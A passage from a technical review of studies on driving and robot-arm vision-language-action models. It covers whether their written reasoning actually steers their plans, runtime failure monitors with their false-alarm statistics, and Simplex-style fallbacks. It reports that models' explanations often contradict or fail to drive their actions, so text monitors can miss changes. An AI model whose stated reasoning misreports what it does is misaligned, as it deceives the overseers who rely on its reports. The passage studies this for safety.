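| Pedestrian warning | Pedestrian present | 578 | −0.46 m | −0.78 m |
| Pedestrian warning | No pedestrian | 2,113 | −0.49 m | −0.74 m |
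| "Road ahead is free" | Road free | 493 | +0.64 m | +0.39 m |
| "Road ahead is free" | Road blocked | 386 | +0.55 m | +0.21 m |
| Generic text | Car moving | 2,691 | +0.07 m | +0.14 m |
| Generic text | Car stopped | 879 | +0.96 m | +1.10 m |

The pedestrian warning shortened the plan by about the same distance whether or not a pedestrian was present. The warning's meaning must have mattered, because generic text slightly lengthened the plans of a moving car.

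The result for "Road ahead is free" is harder to interpret because generic text alone made a stopped car plan to move almost a meter, and the number of frames suggests that the car was stopped in all of them. Winter and colleagues suspect that the model associates any explanation with setting off, because explanations in the training data often follow a cue to proceed. They compared the altered plans with plans made from either no text or neutral text of the same length. If the 0.55 m is relative to no text, adding any sentence, regardless of its content, could explain all of it.

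These changes are small on average. A car at 30 km/h covers 25 m in three seconds, so a change of 0.49 m is about 2% of the planned distance. But a few of the changes could still be large, and a stopped car that moves even half a meter toward an obstacle has started to do the wrong thing.

False route instructions also had some effect. Reversing a turn instruction moved the plan an average of 0.65 m toward the new direction in the version with ego state. Asking for a turn where there was no junction moved it only 0.13 m, so the road layout limited the instruction's effect.

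In the researchers' test vehicle, GridDriver wrote its explanation after the plan, so a false explanation could not affect that plan. The same trained model can be vulnerable to this kind of error if it writes the explanation first.

### When the plan contradicts the stated decision

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) found a much weaker connection between stated decisions and planned driving in MindDrive, a model that outputs a speed decision in words and a planned trajectory. The study ran MindDrive on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of short routes in a driving simulator, and used a fixed rule to classify each three-second plan as stopping, slowing, keeping speed or accelerating. The stated decision contradicted the plan on 83.5% of frames. On one route, the stated decision was to maintain a slow or moderate speed in five frames where the plan was to accelerate, and the car hit a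 pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last of these frames.

The 83.5% contradiction rate depends on how the researchers translated MindDrive's phrases into their four classes. "Maintain a moderate speed" could describe a car that goes from 3 to 5 m/s, but the rule would count this as accelerating. When the researchers considered only whether the car would yield, by stopping or slowing, the rate was 19.8%.

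The planned trajectory was usually better than the decision the model stated in words. The two conflicted 66.4% of the time on recorded frames, where the researchers could compare both with what an expert driver did next. The stated decision alone was wrong in 71% of these conflicts, the trajectory alone in 13%, and presumably both in the other 16%, since two conflicting outputs can't both be right.

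One likely cause is poor training labels. The speed labels in MindDrive's training data matched the expert's next three seconds of driving on only 40% of frames. Another is the lack of variety among the seven candidate trajectories that the decision selects from. All seven belonged to the same class on 86% of the frames in a smaller sample. When the researchers forced MindDrive to make a different decision, its plan followed that decision on only 27% to 30% of frames.

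Commit2Drive starts from MindDrive's trained planner but changes the training labels and how the model connects to the planner. The model states a decision with a target, such as slowing to 4 m/s, and the labels come from what the expert did. A lookup table converts the decision into a code for the planner.

Each recorded scene contains only one decision, so the planner can learn to copy the expert from the scene and ignore the code that passes on the decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore generated alternatives for each scene by keeping the expert's path and changing the speed, then removed those that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. The planner then had to produce different plans for the same scene, and only the code indicated which one. A version trained without these alternatives had a contradiction rate of 25%, compared with 2% for the version trained with them.

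The finished model contradicted itself on 1.8% of frames from ten of the simulator routes. Its plans followed a forced decision at least 99% of the time. It succeeded on 55.9% of all 220 routes, compared with 46.6% for MindDrive on the same computer. MindDrive's developers had reported 55.1%, so the improvement in driving may be small.

Commit2Drive's stated decision contradicted the car's motion over the next three seconds on 52.4% of frames. The model makes a new plan at every step, and each new decision can replace the last. A passenger might read "slowing down" and watch the car slow for half a second before the next plan speeds it up again. SimLingo, another driving model, had the opposite pattern, with statements that contradicted its plans on 49.3% of frames but its executed motion on only 21.0%.

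### How text reaches the trajectory

Model design explains much of the difference between GridDriver and MindDrive. In GridDriver, every word of the explanation can affect the plan that follows it, while in MindDrive the decision only selects among nearly identical plans. In a third model, OmniDrive, the part that produces the trajectory does not receive the written reasoning, so a false sentence in that reasoning cannot affect the plan.

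In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models in which the text could affect the driving. They deleted each model's reasoning or rewrote the decision in it, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". They then subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, so that a model reacting to any new wording would not appear to react to meaning. For comparison, they blanked the cameras.

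| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

The figures are average distances between the original and changed trajectories. ORION's figures come from 799 scenes in one collection, and the others come from 349 driving events in another. The negative figure means that the rewritten decision moved ORION's plan slightly less than the paraphrase did.

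Reversing the decision had no measurable effect in ORION, which fits its design, because its planner receives a single internal summary from the language model instead of the text. AutoVLA's result fits its design less well. It produces its text and trajectory as one sequence, so the plan can use every word, but deleting the text moved the plan more than twice as far as rewriting the decision. The plan apparently depends more on having some text in the usual place than on what the text means.

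The two Alpamayo models, from the chipmaker Nvidia, are the most informative comparison because they have the same architecture. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that a separate network produces the trajectory while reading the language model's stored internal state, which covers the camera images, the car's recent motion and the written reasoning. Replacing the decision with its negation moved the planned trajectory by 0.10 m in Alpamayo-R1 and 0.60 m in Alpamayo 1.5. According to Manalu and colleagues, the models differ only in that 1.5 was later also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and receives a score for each attempt. Training therefore strongly affects whether text steers the car, provided the architecture allows it to.

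Even in Alpamayo 1.5, a rewritten decision moved the plan only about a fifth as far as blank cameras did, though that is still a large shift because driving without cameras is an extreme failure. The end of the plan moved 2.1 m on average, enough to take a car out of its lane if the shift is sideways.

### Matching text that does not steer

A model's explanation can match its plan without influencing it. AutoVLA's trajectory went in the stated direction in 187 of the 202 scenes where its text described moving left or right, but rewriting the decisions in that text had little effect on the trajectory. AutoVLA also receives a route instruction, which could produce both the words "turn left" and the left turn. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) therefore treats agreement between reasoning and action as necessary but not sufficient to show that the reasoning contributed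 to the action.

Alpamayo 1.5 had the reverse problem. Changing its text changed its planned trajectory, but the trajectory went in the stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as expected by chance. The measurement may be too strict, because it is based only on which side the trajectory ends. A car that steers slightly left around a parked truck on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it started.

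A second audit reached a different conclusion about steering. In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded clips. By their rules, every stated nudge matched the trajectory, but the car kept going in 37.9% of the cases where the text described a stop. Manalu and colleagues had found that the same model went in its stated direction in only 59 of 121 scenes. These results are hard to reconcile unless the scoring rules differ, so a percentage for "consistency" is of little use without the rule used to calculate it.

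The rule for stops may also exaggerate the problem. A stop counted only if the car was almost stationary at the end of its planned trajectory, so a plan to stop at a sign and then drive on would fail. Mayumu and colleagues give an average consistency of 48.3%, lower than any score they report for a single action. Explanations without a recognizable action may count as failures in that average.

They also blurred the front camera image and covered 10% of it. In 38 of 265 trials (14.3%), the trajectory changed but the text stayed exactly the same, so anyone monitoring the text would have missed the change. In most other trials, both outputs changed, which the researchers classify as faithful. But the model's output is partly random, and on 88 of the 100 clips it had written different explanations for the same unaltered images. Some of the changes could therefore be due to chance.

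Manalu and colleagues changed the images more cleanly by erasing the object that the model had given as its reason for acting, such as a stopped truck. None of the new explanations cited the missing object, but the plan did not always follow the new explanation. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 switched from nudging right to nudging left in its text, while its trajectory stayed about the same.

An earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found that they could plan well without it. The study suggested that reasoning is a by-product of planning rather than its cause. This may be true of some models, but as Manalu and colleagues point out, the comparison tests whether training on reasoning improves planning, not whether a model that already writes its reasoning will follow a false sentence.

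### Rewarding agreement

Nvidia tried to use training to strengthen the connection between a model's reasoning and its driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a reward for making the two agree. Software converts the planned trajectory into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the actions stated in the reasoning text. The model earns one point if both speed and steering match, and none otherwise. Nvidia tested the reward on a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters.

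| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With a reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With an added reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With an added reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding good reasoning alone improved the model's explanations but made them agree less with its actions. Its average trajectory error also rose, from 2.12 m to 2.19 m, so a developer who judged the model only by its text would have wrongly thought it had improved. The second reward corrected the agreement but did not reduce close encounters, which fell substantially only when Nvidia penalized unsafe trajectories directly.

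The agreement reward is also the same whether a model changes its plan to fit the text or its text to fit the plan. Only changing the plan gives the text more influence over the car.

The audits of Alpamayo-R1 do not show whether reinforcement learning gives a model's text more influence over its driving plans. Manalu and colleagues report that the version they tested had no such training, and Mayumu and colleagues probably tested the same public version. Alpamayo 1.5 did have it, and its plans were more sensitive to the meaning of its text. This suggests that the rewards gave the text more influence, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

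### What a false statement gains from a tighter connection

An engineer investigating a sudden stop can learn something from the text explanation if that text helped produce the car's plan. Otherwise, the explanation may sound plausible but have nothing to do with the stop. Making the plan depend more on the text therefore makes explanations more informative, but it also increases the effect a false statement can have on how the car drives.

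In MindDrive's figures, the stated decision and the plan conflicted on 66.4% of recorded frames, and in 71% of those conflicts only the stated decision was wrong. If the developers had forced every plan to follow the stated decision without first improving the decisions, they would have replaced a correct plan with a wrong one on about 47% of all frames and corrected a wrong plan on about 9%.

Commit2Drive reduces this risk with better labels and a list of facts from the car's perception software, such as a red light or a pedestrian ahead. The list is meant to rule out unsafe decisions, but if the software misses a pedestrian, the model may still decide to accelerate, and the planner will almost always carry out that decision.

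Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, adjust how strongly the text steers Alpamayo 1.5. The model turns random numbers into a trajectory in several small steps. At each step, their method calculates one update with the reasoning and one without it, then combines them:

update = without text + w × (with text − without text).

The value w sets how much the text influences the plan. At w = 0 the text has no effect, at w = 1 the model works as usual, and at w = 2 the text has twice its usual influence. In one scene, the model wrote that it should change lanes when a lane change was impossible, and the planned path left the recorded one. Raising w made the planned path turn further. The model produced this false statement itself, whereas the false sentences in the other experiments were inserted, but this is only one example.

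The researchers then tested Alpamayo 1.5 in 300 simulated driving scenes at each of three fixed values of w, and with a controller that set w at every step.

| Influence of the text | Scenes passed | At-fault collisions | Error on recorded scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (w = 0) | 243 | 21 | 3.3% lower than usual |
| Half (w = 0.5) | 254 | 10 | 10.3% lower |
| Usual (w = 1) | 252 | 13 | – |
| Chosen at each step | 262 | 7 | 16.5% lower |

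The car had the most collisions without the reasoning text, so the text seems to do more good than harm. Removing it also puts the model in a situation unlike its training, which could explain some of the collisions. Halving the text's influence led to slightly fewer collisions than usual. Seo and Joa ran each scene only once per setting, so chance could explain differences of this size.

A controller of this kind can limit the effect of a false statement without detecting it. By contrast, the run-time check in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares the reasoning with the trajectory, so it could flag a trajectory that contradicts the reasoning but not a false sentence that the car follows.

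### From a changed plan to a dangerous drive

Most of these experiments are open-loop tests, in which the model plans from a recorded frame and its plan does not affect what happens next. Such tests can be misleading. In Seo and Joa's experiments, removing the text made the plans slightly more accurate on recorded scenes but led to more collisions when the model drove the car. GridDriver's half-meter changes therefore cannot be converted into a collision rate.

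As with false detections, the effect of a false statement on a real drive also depends on how long it lasts, which tests on separate frames cannot measure.

Experiments that insert a false sentence also don't show how often a model would write one itself. In a sample of GridDriver's own explanations, the main statement was wrong about 13% of the time. Mayumu and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 8.9% for Alpamayo-R1. Neither figure separates harmless mistakes from those that could make the car's motion dangerous.

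The models are small, too. MindDrive and Commit2Drive use language models with 0.5 billion parameters, and even Alpamayo-R1 has only about 10 billion. Larger models might be better at detecting when a sentence contradicts the images, or they might follow text more closely. These experiments don't show which is more likely. Nvidia reports that Alpamayo-R1 drove a test car in city traffic without human intervention, but the demonstration did not test the effect of false text.

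Simulators can also miss the danger of braking for a false warning. In Nvidia's simulated tests, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so a driver behind cannot react when it brakes. Seo and Joa count only frontal and side collisions as the car's fault, so a car that stopped for a pedestrian who wasn't there and was hit from behind could still pass the test. A better test would keep the false warning in place for several seconds, let traffic behind the car react, and count hard braking and rear-end collisions as well.

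## Tests of monitors that watch the model while it runs

A runtime monitor watches a model during operation and flags likely failures. Unlike a verifier, which screens plans before the robot moves, a monitor checks a task already under way. Detecting a mistake early, such as a robot carrying an empty gripper to the stove, reduces the damage. Most published tests involve robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs), and most of the monitors are small neural networks.

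### What a monitor can read

Many monitors read the VLA's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it turns an image into a movement. Researchers train a small network, called a probe, to estimate from these numbers whether the task is going wrong. The VLA already computes these numbers, so the probe adds almost no delay.

Other monitors look for disagreement between actions. If a VLA generates ten movements for the same scene and they go in different directions, it may be about to fail. Comparing the overlapping parts of successive chunks of movement takes less compute, but *FailureSpot* (2026) notes that this is impossible for OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time. Disagreement reveals erratic behavior but not confident mistakes, so *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) adds a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is making progress on its task.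 *VLA-FAIL* (2026) instead adds a signal from the VLA's activations, which can reveal a failure before the robot moves erratically.

A monitor can also estimate how much of the task is complete and raise an alarm if the robot falls behind schedule. Or it can compare the robot's commanded motion with its observed motion. If the arm's joints have moved but the camera image has not changed, the image is probably out of date.

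### A risk score at each moment

*SAFE* (2025) introduced a probe meant to work on tasks it was not trained on. The researchers had VLAs attempt a range of tasks and labeled each run as a success or a failure. For the tests on a real robot arm, they collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks. They recorded the VLA's final-layer activations throughout each run, trained the probe on some of the tasks and tested it on the others.

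The probe converts the activations into a risk score at every step. One version scores each step from 0 to 1 and adds up the scores, so the total rises faster when a run is going badly. Another keeps a memory of earlier steps and outputs a single value between 0 and 1. Either version raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. In one simulated run, OpenVLA missed the object but went on to the placing movement, an error called a state hallucination, and the alarm went off.

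On unfamiliar simulated tasks, the monitor's peak score was higher for a failed run than for a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measures based on the VLA's own confidence in its output averaged only 54% to 62%, so a confident VLA is not much more likely to succeed.

### Conformal prediction

*SAFE* sets the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that does not assume that the data follow a particular distribution. Suppose a developer collects 19 successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and uses the highest of the 19 as the threshold. If there is a new successful run under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has a 1 in 20, or 5%, chance of crossing the threshold.

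In general, for n successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest of the peak scores, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. With fewer than 19 runs, the method cannot support a 5% limit. *SAFE* applies the same principle but varies the threshold during the run, because scores normally change as a task proceeds.

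The guarantee limits only false alarms on successful runs, and it holds only if the new runs and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new kitchen, a different lamp or an updated VLA can break this condition.

The 5% is also an average over many sets of calibration runs. With only 19 runs, about one developer in seven would get a threshold that stops more than 10% of successful tasks (0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135).

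The guarantee does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that assigned random scores would meet the same 5% limit on false alarms and miss 95% of failures.

### What false alarms cost

A 5% false-alarm rate stops one successful task in twenty. The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the robot fails:

share of alarms that are real = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F),

where p is the share of tasks that fail, D is the share of failures that the monitor detects, and F is the false-alarm rate. The table assumes a robot that performs 480 tasks a day and a monitor with D = 70% and F = 5%.

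| Tasks that succeed | False alarms a day | Failures caught | Failures missed | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 34 | 14 | 61% |
| 99% | 24 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 24 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 1.4% |

The same monitor becomes less useful as the robot improves, because a larger share of its alarms are false. When the robot succeeds 90% of the time, most alarms point to real failures. At 99.9%, an operator would get about 70 false alarms for every real failure, and would probably stop checking them.

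A false alarm may delay a robot arm by a few seconds, but in a car it can be dangerous. Driving also doesn't divide naturally into tasks. If a carmaker calibrated a monitor on one-minute stretches of driving and allowed false alarms in 5% of them, the car would intervene needlessly about three times an hour. If it intervened by braking hard, the monitor would create the same hazard as a model that detects pedestrians who aren't there.

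### Unfamiliar tasks and scenes

Monitors do worse when conditions change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested *SAFE* on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter, different lighting and reworded instructions. With the VLA π0 and a nominal false-alarm limit of 5%, *SAFE* had an F1 score of 0.15. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. More than half of the runs failed, so this score implies that the monitor caught roughly 9% of the failures.

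The researchers then changed scenes and instructions, ran the robot again, and added these runs to the training and calibration data. This raised the score to 0.24, and the monitor caught roughly 15% of failures. Adding the runs only to the training data raised the score to 0.41. In simulation, including many more kinds of change generally did not help.

F1 does not count successful runs that a monitor correctly leaves unflagged, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, higher than any of these monitors scored with π0 on the real arm. The calibration data for the original conditions contained only 14 successful runs, too few for a strict 5% guarantee. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change.

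Part of the problem may be how *SAFE* labels its training data. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, *SAFE* labels the whole run a failure, including the good grasp. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a probe without anyone having to mark when the failure began. It requires the highest failure score in a failed run to exceed the highest in a successful one. It also trains the probe to give higher scores after the sharpest jump in a failed run than before it.

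They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone.

| Test | *SAFE*, running total | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm, familiar cube tasks | 99.2% | 96.6% |
| Real arm, unfamiliar cube tasks | 79.7% | 91.4% |
| Real arm, unfamiliar kitchen tasks | 87.8% | 97.2% |
| Simulation (VLABench), unfamiliar tasks | 64.1% | 71.3% |

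The new training method helped on unfamiliar tasks, but these results are averages over permitted false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. Few factories would accept a monitor that stopped 20% of successful runs, and at a balanced accuracy of 71.3%, such a monitor would catch about 63% of failures.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses data only from successful runs. It labels each moment of a run with the share of time remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and trains a linear probe to estimate this number from the VLA's activations. If a task usually takes 20 seconds, the estimate should be about 0.5 after 10 seconds. An estimate of 0.9 at that point means the robot is far behind.

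On unfamiliar tasks with a real arm, this probe scored a moment after a failure higher than a normal moment 81% of the time, compared with 60% and 51% for the two versions of *SAFE*. On one familiar task, pouring coffee beans without spilling, the figure was only 26%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that a few spilled beans barely change the image or the activations. Chance may also have contributed, because there were only 20 runs of each task. A monitor would still need to detect small spills if the robot were pouring boiling water.

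*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) addressed the missing guarantee. Its method tests possible thresholds on both successful and failed runs. It accepts only those that, with 90% confidence, keep false alarms within a set limit and detect at least a set share of failures in time. In four to seven of 14 experiments, depending on the target, no threshold qualified and the method returned none.

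When the method did return a threshold, the false-alarm limit and the detection target were both met every time on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of cases and the detection target was met in 57% to 90%. The false-alarm result is a large improvement over the usual conformal methods, which stayed within their limit on unfamiliar tasks in at most 21% of experiments, but it is not a guarantee. A developer also needs enough failed runs to calibrate the method, and these become harder to collect as the robot improves.

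### Detecting a frozen camera

Some faults are easier to detect because they break a simple physical relationship. In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the joint positions and recent commands to calculate where the gripper should appear in the camera image, then compare this with where it does appear. They tested the method on π0 in 40 simulated tasks.

When the camera images lagged three frames behind the robot, π0's success rate fell from 92.6% to 76.2%. A method that corrected the images and checked the resulting movements raised it to 86.0%. A simpler monitor that stopped the robot whenever the images were old reduced success to zero, because the delay never ended.

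The researchers also froze the camera image partway through a task. Without protection, the robot usually kept acting on the old image. With the monitor, it stopped in time in all 2,000 trials, after an average of two small movements. A version without the stopping mechanism made 259 further movements on average.

This is the best detection result in any of these tests, but it applies to only one kind of fault. If the robot smoothly picks up the wrong mug, its commanded and observed motions agree, so the monitor has no mismatch to detect. Yu and colleagues also note that stopping the arm does not guarantee that it avoids a collision.

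### Whether the warning comes in time

Many tests count an alarm as a detection even if it comes after the damage is done, such as after a glass has broken. Bhardwaj and colleagues show how much the timing matters. The table gives the share of failures detected by each point in a simulated run, with thresholds set so that false alarms stopped 5% of successful runs.

| Monitor | First quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
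|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| *SAFE*, running total | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| *SAFE*, with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |

The version of *SAFE* that caught the most failures by the end of a task had caught the fewest by the halfway point. Some of the late detections add little, because a simple timer could also detect that a task has taken too long.

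Podolinsky and colleagues compared the timing of alarms with the moment of failure, which they defined as the point at which the mistake becomes obvious or a person would step in. On a real robot arm, averaged over all false-alarm rates up to 40%, their monitor caught 48% of failures by that moment on familiar tasks and 26% on an unfamiliar one. The version of *SAFE* with memory caught 25% on the unfamiliar task. For about three-quarters of the failures on that task, each monitor raised the alarm after that moment or not at all.

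Even an alarm that sounds before the failure can be too late to prevent harm, because the machine needs time and space to stop. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s. The robot travels 0.30 m during a reaction time of 0.25 seconds and another 0.45 m while braking. With a safety margin of 0.20 m, it needs 0.95 m of clear floor.

A slow monitor adds to this distance. In the simulated tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, the VLA produced new activations every 0.4 seconds, during which the warehouse robot would travel another 0.48 m. Park and colleagues tested a vision-language model as a monitor. It took 2.3 seconds per judgment, during which the robot would travel 2.8 m at the same speed, and it was less accurate than their probe, which took a thousandth of a second.

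*RESCUE* (2026) concludes that researchers should evaluate monitors together with the interventions they trigger. This makes sense because a 26% chance of an early warning may be valuable if the robot can still put down the glass it is holding, but worthless if it has already let go.

### Miss rates and integrity levels

The share of failures that a monitor misses resembles a probability of failure on demand, so readers may compare it with the limits for safety integrity levels (SILs). The limit for SIL 1 is 10%, which means reducing risk at least tenfold, and each higher level requires a further tenfold reduction.

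| Monitor and test | Failures missed | Reduction in undetected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, simulated tasks | 36% | 2.8 times |
| *SAFE* with memory, same tasks | 28% | 3.6 times |
| *SAFE* with a running total, same tasks | 23% | 4.3 times |
| Yu and colleagues, frozen camera | 0 of 2,000 | At least 670 times, with 95% confidence |

None of the three general monitors reaches the factor of 10 required for SIL 1, even when late alarms count as detections. The frozen-camera result is in the SIL 2 range, but it covers only one simulated fault.

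By the rule of three, a monitor would have to catch 30 representative failures in a row to support a miss rate below 10%, and 30,000 in a row to support one below the SIL 4 limit of 0.01%. Bhardwaj and colleagues had 60 failed runs on their real robot arm, a typical number for this research.

The comparison still makes the monitors look better than they are, because SILs based on failure on demand are for functions needed less than once a year. If a robot fails at six tasks an hour, its monitor misses 23% of these failures, and only one in 1,000 missed failures is dangerous, then the robot has about 0.0014 dangerous failures per hour, roughly 140 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

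These monitors also detect failed tasks, but π0 completed many of its hazardous tasks. A probe trained to separate success from failure might well give such a run a low risk score. A monitor needs training data or rules about harm to count as protection against it.

### Monitors that engineers can certify

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) proposes FAME, a system that uses small programs as monitors instead of a neural network. Engineers write safety requirements as precise rules, and software turns each rule into a monitoring program. The rule in the paper's experiment required a car's pedestrian detector to keep its confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of camera frames while a pedestrian was within 30 m ahead.

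The monitor was tested in a driving simulator with YOLOv4, a conventional object detector rather than a foundation model. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes, which puts the true false-alarm rate below 3.6% with 95% confidence. In 100 difficult scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the safety requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of the 29, low sun blinded the camera and a pedestrian disappeared from the detector's output for 12 frames. The monitor flagged the disappearance because the detector had been tracking the pedestrian just before.

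Like other simple protective systems, such a monitor can stay the same when the model changes, and engineers can assess it even if they cannot assess the model. They can read the rule, check the program against it, and measure how long the program takes to run. In the experiment, the monitor used less than 0.1% of the processor time the detector needed.

Yang and Wang argue that this offers a path to certification under ISO 26262, which lets engineers divide a demanding requirement between independent parts. For example, they suggest pairing an AI component in an ASIL D function with a monitor verified to ASIL B. But this pairing satisfies ASIL D only if the AI component also meets ASIL B. If nobody can show that the AI component meets any level, the monitor and the mechanism that stops the car must meet ASIL D on their own.

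The test results are far from that standard. The monitor missed two of 31 failures, a miss rate of 6.5%. That is within the range for SIL 1, but the 95% upper bound of about 19% is not. In both missed cases, the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the rules and propose a new rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian a statue. The monitor can check this rule in a simulator, where the true identity of every object is available, but on a road it would need another sensor to establish that the "statue" is a person.

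Even a correctly built rule-based monitor can miss a failure that no rule covers or that leaves no trace in the signals it receives. Rules are also harder to write for a VLA than for a pedestrian detector. "Keep the gripper out of this zone" is easy to express, but "don't pour water on anyone" requires the monitor to recognize people and water.

Learned probes can pick up signs of failure that nobody specified, but they also need safety assurance. A probe learns from examples, so it can miss failures unlike those it was trained on, just as the VLA can fail in situations unlike its training data. If people's safety depends on the probe's alarm, the probe is part of the safety function, and the manufacturer has to justify it as strictly as any other learned component used for that purpose. A probe is also trained on the activations of one version of the VLA, and further training changes those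 activations. Podolinsky and colleagues can retrain their probe in seven seconds, but a manufacturer would still have to collect new examples of success and failure to measure how well the retrained probe works.

For now, a learned monitor is easiest to justify as an addition to a certified stop. If it detects 70% of failures early enough for the robot to correct them, the stop is needed less than a third as often. The manufacturer can benefit without relying on the monitor in the safety case, provided that false alarms don't create new hazards.

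## Fallback designs for when the model fails

A monitor's alarm is useful only if the machine can then do something safer than what the model proposed. This fallback may be switching to a simpler controller, stopping, or handing control to a person.

In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his plane began to dive. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At the third call, an automatic system leveled the wings and pulled the plane up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce run time assurance, in which a safety mechanism overrides a controller that nobody has proved safe. The mechanism does not depend on how that controller works, so it can protect a plane whether a person or a neural network is flying it.

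### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind, Simplex, combines a capable but unproven controller with a simple, proven one. A switch gives control to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the system back to safety. Engineers have to prove the switch correct as well.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. The program can use a fast, unverified method because it can quickly check whether the resulting list is in order. If the list is wrong or late, the program uses a slow, verified method instead. A machine often has no such check, because nobody can say which steering command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after the command, which is easier to determine.

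For a car heading toward a wall, the simple controller just brakes. The switch has to act while the distance to the wall is still at least

v²/(2a) + v × t,

where v is the speed, a is the braking deceleration and t is the time until the next check. At 100 km/h, with braking at 8 m/s² and ten checks a second, this is 48 + 3 = 51 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes such a margin for movement between checks as a common technique. A switch that waits until the car breaks a safety rule acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the extreme case of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid it.

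The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote. Sha explains that the normal controller should keep the plane within the limits that the secondary one can handle.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasizes that the simple fallback controller does not have to do the same job as the more capable main controller. For example, a delivery robot's fallback only has to stop the robot safely, not deliver the parcel. The fallback can also stay the same when developers update the model. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that developers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with such a mechanism in place.

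*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a later variant that checks the fallback controller's planned commands during operation, so the controller doesn't have to be proven safe in advance. If a new plan fails the check, the machine continues with the last plan that passed. In one simulated case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. The safety guarantee still depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

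### Filters and limits

A safety filter changes an unsafe command instead of replacing the whole controller. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds one to TransFuser v6, a learned driving model. The filter has five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering at speed. Each rule limits acceleration or steering, and the filter chooses the permitted command closest to the model's own.

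The rule for following another vehicle requires a gap of at least

v²/(2a) − u²/(2b) + v × d,

where v and a are the car's speed and braking deceleration, u and b are those of the vehicle ahead, and d is the delay before the brakes respond. If both vehicles are moving at 100 km/h, the car can brake at 6 m/s², the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s², and the delay is half a second, the gap must be 64 − 48 + 14 = 30 m.

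### How much risk remains

Suppose a planner proposes a hazardous action once per 100 hours, its monitor misses 5% of these actions, and the fallback fails in 1% of handovers. The rate of dangerous failures is

0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour,

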